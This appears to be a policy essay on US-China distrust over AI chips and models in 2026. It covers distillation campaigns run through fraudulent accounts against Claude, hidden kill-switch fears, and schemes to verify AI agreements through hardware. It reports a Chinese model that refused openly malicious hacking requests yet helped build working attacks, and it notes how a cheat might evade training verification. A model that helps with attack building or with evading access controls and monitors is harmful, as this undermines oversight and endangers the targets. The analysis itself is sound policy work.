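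Beijing also discourages the use of American models. In 2023 the state newspaper *China Daily* warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation, and China's payments industry association told members' staff not to upload confidential information to such tools. Rules adopted that year let the CAC have foreign AI services blocked if they break Chinese law. The rules' content requirements would make it hard for ChatGPT to operate legally in China even if OpenAI wanted to. The warning about confidential information is reasonable, and American employers have given their staff the same warning. The disinformation warning is about slant, and Beijing has offered less evidence of slant in American models than CAISI has in Chinese ones.

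### The distillation dispute

American developers have their own reason to distrust Chinese customers, who may be collecting a model's answers to train a rival model, a technique called distillation. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the rival model can learn those too. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

Anthropic announced on 23 February 2026 that three Chinese companies had done this to Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

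The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic says it spotted the campaigns because many accounts sent similar questions, shared payment methods and followed the same timing. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers through metadata, the technical details attached to each request.

OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an American website on law and policy. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns and promised to help American companies identify them (AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026)). The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would list the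 companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Anthropic competes with the three Chinese labs it accuses of distilling Claude, and it has not published the underlying records. None of the labs had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. But Chinese sources offer support for the accusation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers. Researchers who describe this practice in published papers probably do not consider it theft.

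China's Ministry of Commerce rejected US accusations of AI distillation on 9 September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the issue as an excuse for a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

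The ministry is right about the technique, but Anthropic objects to how the companies got access. Using false accounts to get around a ban is not normal commercial practice. Anthropic has a weaker legal claim over the answers themselves, because American copyright generally requires a human author. Its case therefore rests mainly on the breach of its terms of service. Fortune (2026) describes a debate over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

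The charge of a double standard also has some merit. American developers trained their models on books and websites without asking most of the owners, many of whom have sued. DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone, including American companies, train other models on R1's answers, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

It is uncertain how much Chinese developers gained. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million, or about 0.002 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to replace the basic training, but it could still matter in the last stage, when developers use a much smaller set of carefully chosen answers. DeepSeek has said it used about 800,000 examples at that stage for R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have made a larger difference.

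Kimi K3's uneven abilities may be another clue that it was distilled from American models. It ranked third on a broad index of AI ability in July, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. But in the British and American tests, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. American providers restrict help with hacking, so a model that learned from their models' answers would have had fewer good examples to copy. Or Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills.

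Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 gives mixed evidence about the safeguards of Chinese models in general. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but helped with every task that involved building a working attack. Anthropic further argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says that Chinese progress owes less to ingenuity than it seems, and that collecting and using millions of answers from another model takes advanced chips.

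The second argument is only partly convincing. Claude's answers come from Anthropic's chips, so a Chinese developer that buys those answers benefits from American computing power without importing or renting a processor. It still needs its own chips to train on the answers, but fewer than it would need to discover the same skills by trial and error. This kind of training, called distillation, therefore makes each chip that reaches China more valuable and helps Chinese developers manage with fewer.

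## Why precautions deepen distrust and what could reassure both sides

The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how governments often make each other less safe without meaning to. A state that arms itself for protection also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbours cannot be sure which it intends, so they arm too, and all of them spend more without becoming safer. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether others can tell a defensive step from an offensive one and whether attacking is easier than defending.

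In the dispute over AI chips, defensive and offensive steps look much alike. Nvidia could deliver a location check or a kill switch in the same kind of signed firmware update, which the chip's owner cannot read. Beijing's support for chip factories is just as ambiguous to Washington. The factories would protect China against an American embargo, but they would also reduce the harm China would suffer if it started a war over Taiwan, which might lead to an embargo.

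How quickly an embargo hurts depends on the good. An embargo on gallium hurts within months, but one on chips leaves the buyer time to adapt, because installed chips keep working. A hidden switch that could shut those chips off would remove that time. This helps explain why Beijing worries about such a switch even though nobody has found one.

Even calls for restraint can look hostile. In the weeks before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies asked for stricter regulation of the most advanced models. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called the warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

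### From tracking proposals to tighter controls

In 2025 American politicians proposed location checks on chips as a defence against smuggling. The CAC cited these proposals when it summoned Nvidia that July. Chinese officials then discouraged purchases of the H20, and in November they reportedly ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Nvidia sold fewer chips in China, so Washington had less to withhold and American companies had less to lose from tighter controls. A year later BIS restricted rentals abroad, and Representative Foster now plans a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. If it passes, Chinese officials can say that tracking led to the kill switch they had warned about.

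The evidence for this causal chain is uneven. The tracking proposals clearly gave the CAC something to cite, but Beijing wanted self-reliance long before anyone proposed tracking H20 chips.

Washington has probably lost some leverage, because a threat to stop selling a chip has little force if China is hardly ordering it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. But there is little sign that this loss of leverage caused the November rule. BIS was responding to smuggling and to a legal gap that Chinese developers were using, and it would have had those reasons even if Nvidia's sales in China had been strong.

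Both governments also loosened their restrictions during this period. Washington made it possible to export the H200 chip to China in January 2026, and Beijing let some of the chips in that summer. Mutually reinforcing distrust should have made both steps less likely.

### A game of relying and replacing

A game shows how suspicion alone can do damage. Suppose each government decides whether to rely on the other's supplies or pay for replacements. Each cell gives the outcome's value to the United States, then to China.

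| | China relies | China replaces |
|---|---|---|
| **United States relies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States replaces** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best when they rely on each other, with a payoff of 4 each, because they get good supplies cheaply and neither can hurt the other without being hurt in return. A government that replaces the other's supplies while the other keeps relying on it gets 3, because it is safe but has paid for factories it did not need. The government that relies alone is exposed and gets 1. If each trusts the other to keep relying, neither has a reason to change, since replacing would lower its payoff from 4 to 3.

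Now suppose that Chinese officials think American chips may contain a hidden switch, and that its use would cost China 10. If *p* is the chance that this happens, relying is worth 4 − 10*p* to China when the United States also relies. Replacing is worth 3. China should therefore rely only if:

4 − 10*p* > 3, so *p* < 10 per cent

If China suspects a 15 per cent chance that the switch exists, relying is worth only 2.5 to it, so it replaces. The United States would then get 1 from relying alone and 2 from replacing, so it replaces too, and both end up with 2. If both had relied, the United States would have got 4 and China 2.5, even allowing for its suspicion. The result is the same whether or not the switch exists.

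Doubts about the other side's plans make this worse. If China thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States will replace Chinese supplies anyway, the highest risk of a switch it can accept falls from 10 to 6 per cent:

(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) − 10*p* > 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2

The numbers are invented, and real governments do not choose once between two extremes. China, for example, buys some H200s while it builds up Huawei. But the game is useful for judging proposals. A proposal is good enough if it lowers the suspected chance of a switch from 15 per cent to below 10, or makes the switch less harmful, even if it cannot prove that a chip contains none. If Chinese companies kept enough spare domestic chips to halve the loss, they could accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

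### Conflicting aims and domestic politics

The game assumes that both governments would like to rely on each other if it were safe, but some officials plainly would not. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their technological lead, and the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) urged Trump to preserve American leverage on technology rather than trade it for "tactical stability". Lutnick hoped to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, without suggesting that America should rely on China.

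Someone with that aim would score the outcome in which only China relies at 4 and the one in which both rely at 3. Replacing is better for that person whatever China does, so no proof about any chip will change their choice.

One test of whether fear is the main cause of the restrictions is therefore whether governments loosen them after learning something reassuring. Beijing allowed H200 chips into China in 2026, reportedly because it was short of computing power, although nobody had published anything new about their safety. The June text of the Chip Security Act includes a request for possible relaxations but no commitment to any, even if location checks work. Both cases suggest that the two governments' aims conflict, and that better information would settle only part of the dispute.

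The United States has, however, eased some restrictions after checking how Chinese organisations use American goods. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign organisations whose use of these goods it has been unable to check, and exporters to them face extra conditions. In August 2023 it removed 27 Chinese organisations from the list after completing checks, though these were mostly ordinary companies and universities rather than buyers of the best AI chips.

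Domestic politics explains the timing of many decisions better than fear or strategy does. Nvidia lobbied for the sales that Washington allowed in 2025. The curbs of November 2026 came in the week of the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The Trump administration was also divided at the time over selling advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more pressure from the new Congress in January, because Democrats are signalling that they want stricter controls.

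Beijing seems to understand this. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the same outlet that Chinese officials think splits inside the administration helped drive the latest curbs, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. That may be why Beijing extended its suspension of the metals ban after threatening countermeasures. In a pure security dilemma, it would have read the curbs as a hostile plan and retaliated.

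But lobbying cannot explain why American controls have survived a change of president and several rounds of bargaining. The best explanation combines all three. Conflicting aims set the general direction of policy, and domestic politics explains many of its sudden turns. The security dilemma adds losses that neither side wanted, and it matters most when a government's fears depend on facts that someone could check, such as where a chip is or what its firmware does. The arrangements below are all meant to provide such facts.

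### Britain's Huawei laboratory

When British telephone companies bought equipment from Huawei, Britain had to decide whether to trust Chinese technology, much as Beijing now has to decide whether to trust American technology. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for it, but its staff held British security clearances and could read the source code of the products they tested. From 2014 an oversight board, later chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported each year on the evaluation centre's work.

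In its 2019 report, the board described serious and systematic defects that the laboratory had found in how Huawei wrote software. One product for 4G base stations contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and with known flaws. An operator that fixed one copy could easily have missed another. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

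The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgment was useful to Huawei, but a reviewer who finds a flaw in code usually cannot show why it is there. A government that wanted a backdoor would therefore have good reason to disguise it as a careless programming error.

The staff also struggled to confirm that the software on the equipment matched the source code they had read. They had to build the program from the source code themselves and compare it with Huawei's version, but Huawei's way of building software made this very difficult. Unless reviewers can confirm a match, a company could show them clean code and ship different software.

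The arrangement lost much of its value as proof because of an American precaution, not because of its findings. In May 2020 Washington restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027.

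A similar laboratory in Beijing could examine Nvidia's drivers and firmware. Microsoft offers a partial precedent. It has let Chinese officials inspect the source code of Windows since 2003, though Beijing still banned Windows 8 from government purchases in 2014. Nvidia would have to trust engineers cleared by China with some of its most valuable secrets, and BIS might have to license the disclosure. China would get good evidence about the software if its engineers could rebuild the firmware and confirm that it matches what the chips run, but it would learn little about the circuits.

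### TikTok's American data

TikTok tried to reassure Washington by separating its American data from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. Under a plan called Project Texas, it moved US users' data to servers run by Oracle, an American company, and put a separate US subsidiary in charge of access to it. Oracle would also inspect the code. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan, and it offered the US government the power to shut the service down.

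The government refused to rely on the plan. In court, the Justice Department said that TikTok's source code had about 2 billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. TikTok's engineers would have changed much of the code by then. ByteDance had also damaged its own case in December 2022, when it admitted that employees had obtained American journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking to them.

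Congress passed a law in 2024 to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A year later, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American data and recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15 per cent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent. Oracle stores the data, and the venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. ByteDance's companies still run the advertising and online shopping.

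The main change is who controls the company. Under Project Texas, Washington had to trust a Chinese-owned company to obey rules, and Oracle could only partly check that it did. Washington now trusts a company that has mostly American directors and that American law can reach more easily. Oracle can show who opens the stored data, but it is much harder to prove that the algorithm licensed from ByteDance favours nobody, or that no useful data leaks through the businesses ByteDance still runs.

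China did something similar when Apple moved its Chinese customers' accounts to a state-owned company in Guizhou. Both arrangements reassure the worried government by giving it power over the data and removing the other government's control, so they cannot reassure both. This approach would not work for chips, because even if Beijing required a Chinese company to own every H200 in the country, it would still have to trust Nvidia's design.

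### Open designs for security chips

A buyer can trust the part of a processor that checks its identity and firmware without inspecting the whole processor. Designers can put those checks in a small separate circuit, called a root of trust, and publish its plans. Google and partners announced one such design, OpenTitan, in 2019. A non-profit company in Cambridge, lowRISC, manages the project, and production of the first commercial chips began in 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have published another, Caliptra, which companies can build into data-centre processors.

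Engineers in Shenzhen can read the plans for this small circuit as easily as engineers in California. They can look for a hidden command, test the design in simulation and report what they find, so nobody has to take the designer's word about it. But the design of the other 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H200 stays secret, and it could include a backdoor.

The buyer also has to trust the factory. Publishing a plan does not prove that the chip matches it, and dopant changes of the kind Becker and colleagues described would not appear in the plan. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has proposed a partial check. Silicon lets infrared light through, so a camera can photograph some chips from the back without destroying them. The pictures are too coarse to show single transistors, but they could reveal a large extra circuit, particularly on a chip laid out for inspection.

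Open designs would help most if both governments relied on the same one. If an American location check ran on an open circuit, a Chinese owner could verify that the circuit signs random numbers and does nothing else, and Washington could still check where the chip is. No AI chip on sale today has such a check built in.

### Inspectors from a third country

Neither government wants the other's inspectors in its data centres, so a third country might send inspectors instead. Britain and Norway began studying a similar approach to nuclear disarmament in 2007, looking at how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another had dismantled a warhead. The inspectors needed evidence, but the host could not let them learn how the warhead worked.

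British and Norwegian engineers jointly built a device that measured the radiation from a sealed container and showed only a green or a red light. The host had to trust that the device leaked nothing else, and the inspectors had to trust that the host had not rigged it. One way to satisfy both is to make several copies, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and use the rest. A country that tampered with the devices would risk discovery because it could not know which ones the other side would open.

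An inspector could count a data centre's chips and catch fakes like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. But an inspection cannot show what the chips did before the visit, or that no second data centre exists.

It would also be hard to find a country that both governments trusted. Singapore and Malaysia have the data centres and the expertise, but they need American chips and are acting under threat of American penalties. Switzerland is neutral, but Beijing might object that the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company. A mixed team would be safer, and each government could reject individual inspectors, as states can under nuclear safeguards.

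The US Bureau of Industry and Security already carries out some checks inside China, with help from China's Ministry of Commerce. The 2023 removals from the bureau's Unverified List suggest that Beijing will cooperate when Chinese companies get something definite in return. Building on these checks would be cheaper than creating a new agency.

### Checking AI agreements through hardware

Researchers have also asked how governments could verify an agreement on AI itself, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through interviews and whistleblower protections. If one method failed, a government could still catch a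 violation with the others.

The attached devices would avoid the need to trust Nvidia's firmware. A recorder on the network cables between chips stores digital fingerprints of the traffic. The owner declares what each job was and keeps a sealed copy of its data. Inspectors then choose short stretches of work at random. A trusted computer inside the building repeats them and checks whether the results match the fingerprints. Only the verdict leaves the building, so the owner does not reveal its model.

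Random checks work far better here than they do against a backdoor. Testing 100 H200s from a shipment of 10,000 would probably miss ten altered ones. A secret training run has to occupy many chips for a long time. If it took up 5 per cent of a data centre's work, and inspectors repeated 100 stretches, the chance of missing it would be:

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ = about 0.6 per cent

That figure assumes that the recorder captures everything and a repeated job gives exactly the same answer. AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, and a cheat might hide something in them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology has not yet been built or properly tested.

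The method also doesn't cover chips that an inspector does not know exist. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would address this by placing every cluster larger than 16 H100s under supervision. The PLA laboratory described earlier asked for exactly 16, and a cluster of that size would be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are probably in China, so the two governments would first have to agree on a count, and Chinese owners who declared smuggled chips would be admitting to purchases that Washington regards as crimes.

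Even perfect verification of training would leave much of the present dispute unresolved. It could show that a data centre in Hangzhou trained only the models it declared, but it could not assure Washington that the PLA would never download them, or Beijing that the chips contained no kill switch. Verification would help most if the two governments had a shared limit to enforce, but they have not agreed on one.

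### What the two governments agreed in September and November

Trump and Xi have discussed AI cautiously at all three of their meetings in 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the May summit in Beijing explicitly mentioned technology competition. In July, Reuters reported plans for the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators took the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead, Asia Times (2026) reports. They expected tighter controls to follow, and controls had tightened by November.

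The September summit in Washington produced two commitments on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same commitments in almost the same words, but called the technology "super intelligence".

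Neither text covers chips or data, or defines an incident. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House did raise the supply of rare earths in its account of the summit, aiming to return shipments to "appropriate levels". So the two sides can address a disputed supply in writing when they want to.

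A written promise does not reassure anybody for long if the two governments disagree about what it says. The White House's account of the October 2025 truce, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), lists Chinese commitments to end retaliation against American chipmakers and to "effectively eliminate" controls on rare earths. But Beijing only suspended its October controls, and ten months later American officials were still asking for more shipments.

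A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a faulty update stopped thousands of H200s in Tencent's data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials might conclude that Washington had used its switch. An American denial alone would do little to persuade them otherwise. But if American engineers could send the details of the fault within an hour, and Chinese engineers could confirm them, the governments might avoid a confrontation.

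It is unclear whether the channel would cover a broken chip, because Bessent has described it as a way to give swift notice of serious incidents involving either side's models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public documents did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the governments start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information.

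The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS filed its rule on rented chips. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI "under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Compliance would be harder to check than a training run, because an army could remove human control from a weapon by changing its software.

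The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention chips or data either, although Xi asked both sides to address each other's concerns on trade. Bessent discussed chips afterwards, but as a matter of American policy, saying Washington had "curtailed" remote access. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology or rare earths.

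George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that agricultural trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results can build trust. That is a reason to leave the hardest subjects until later, but the two governments would learn nothing about each other's chips from trading soybeans. They would learn more from a small technical exchange, such as a joint test of an open location check on a few hundred H200s that both already know are in China. Washington would find out whether the method works on real equipment, and Chinese engineers could see everything the chips sent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their truce expires.
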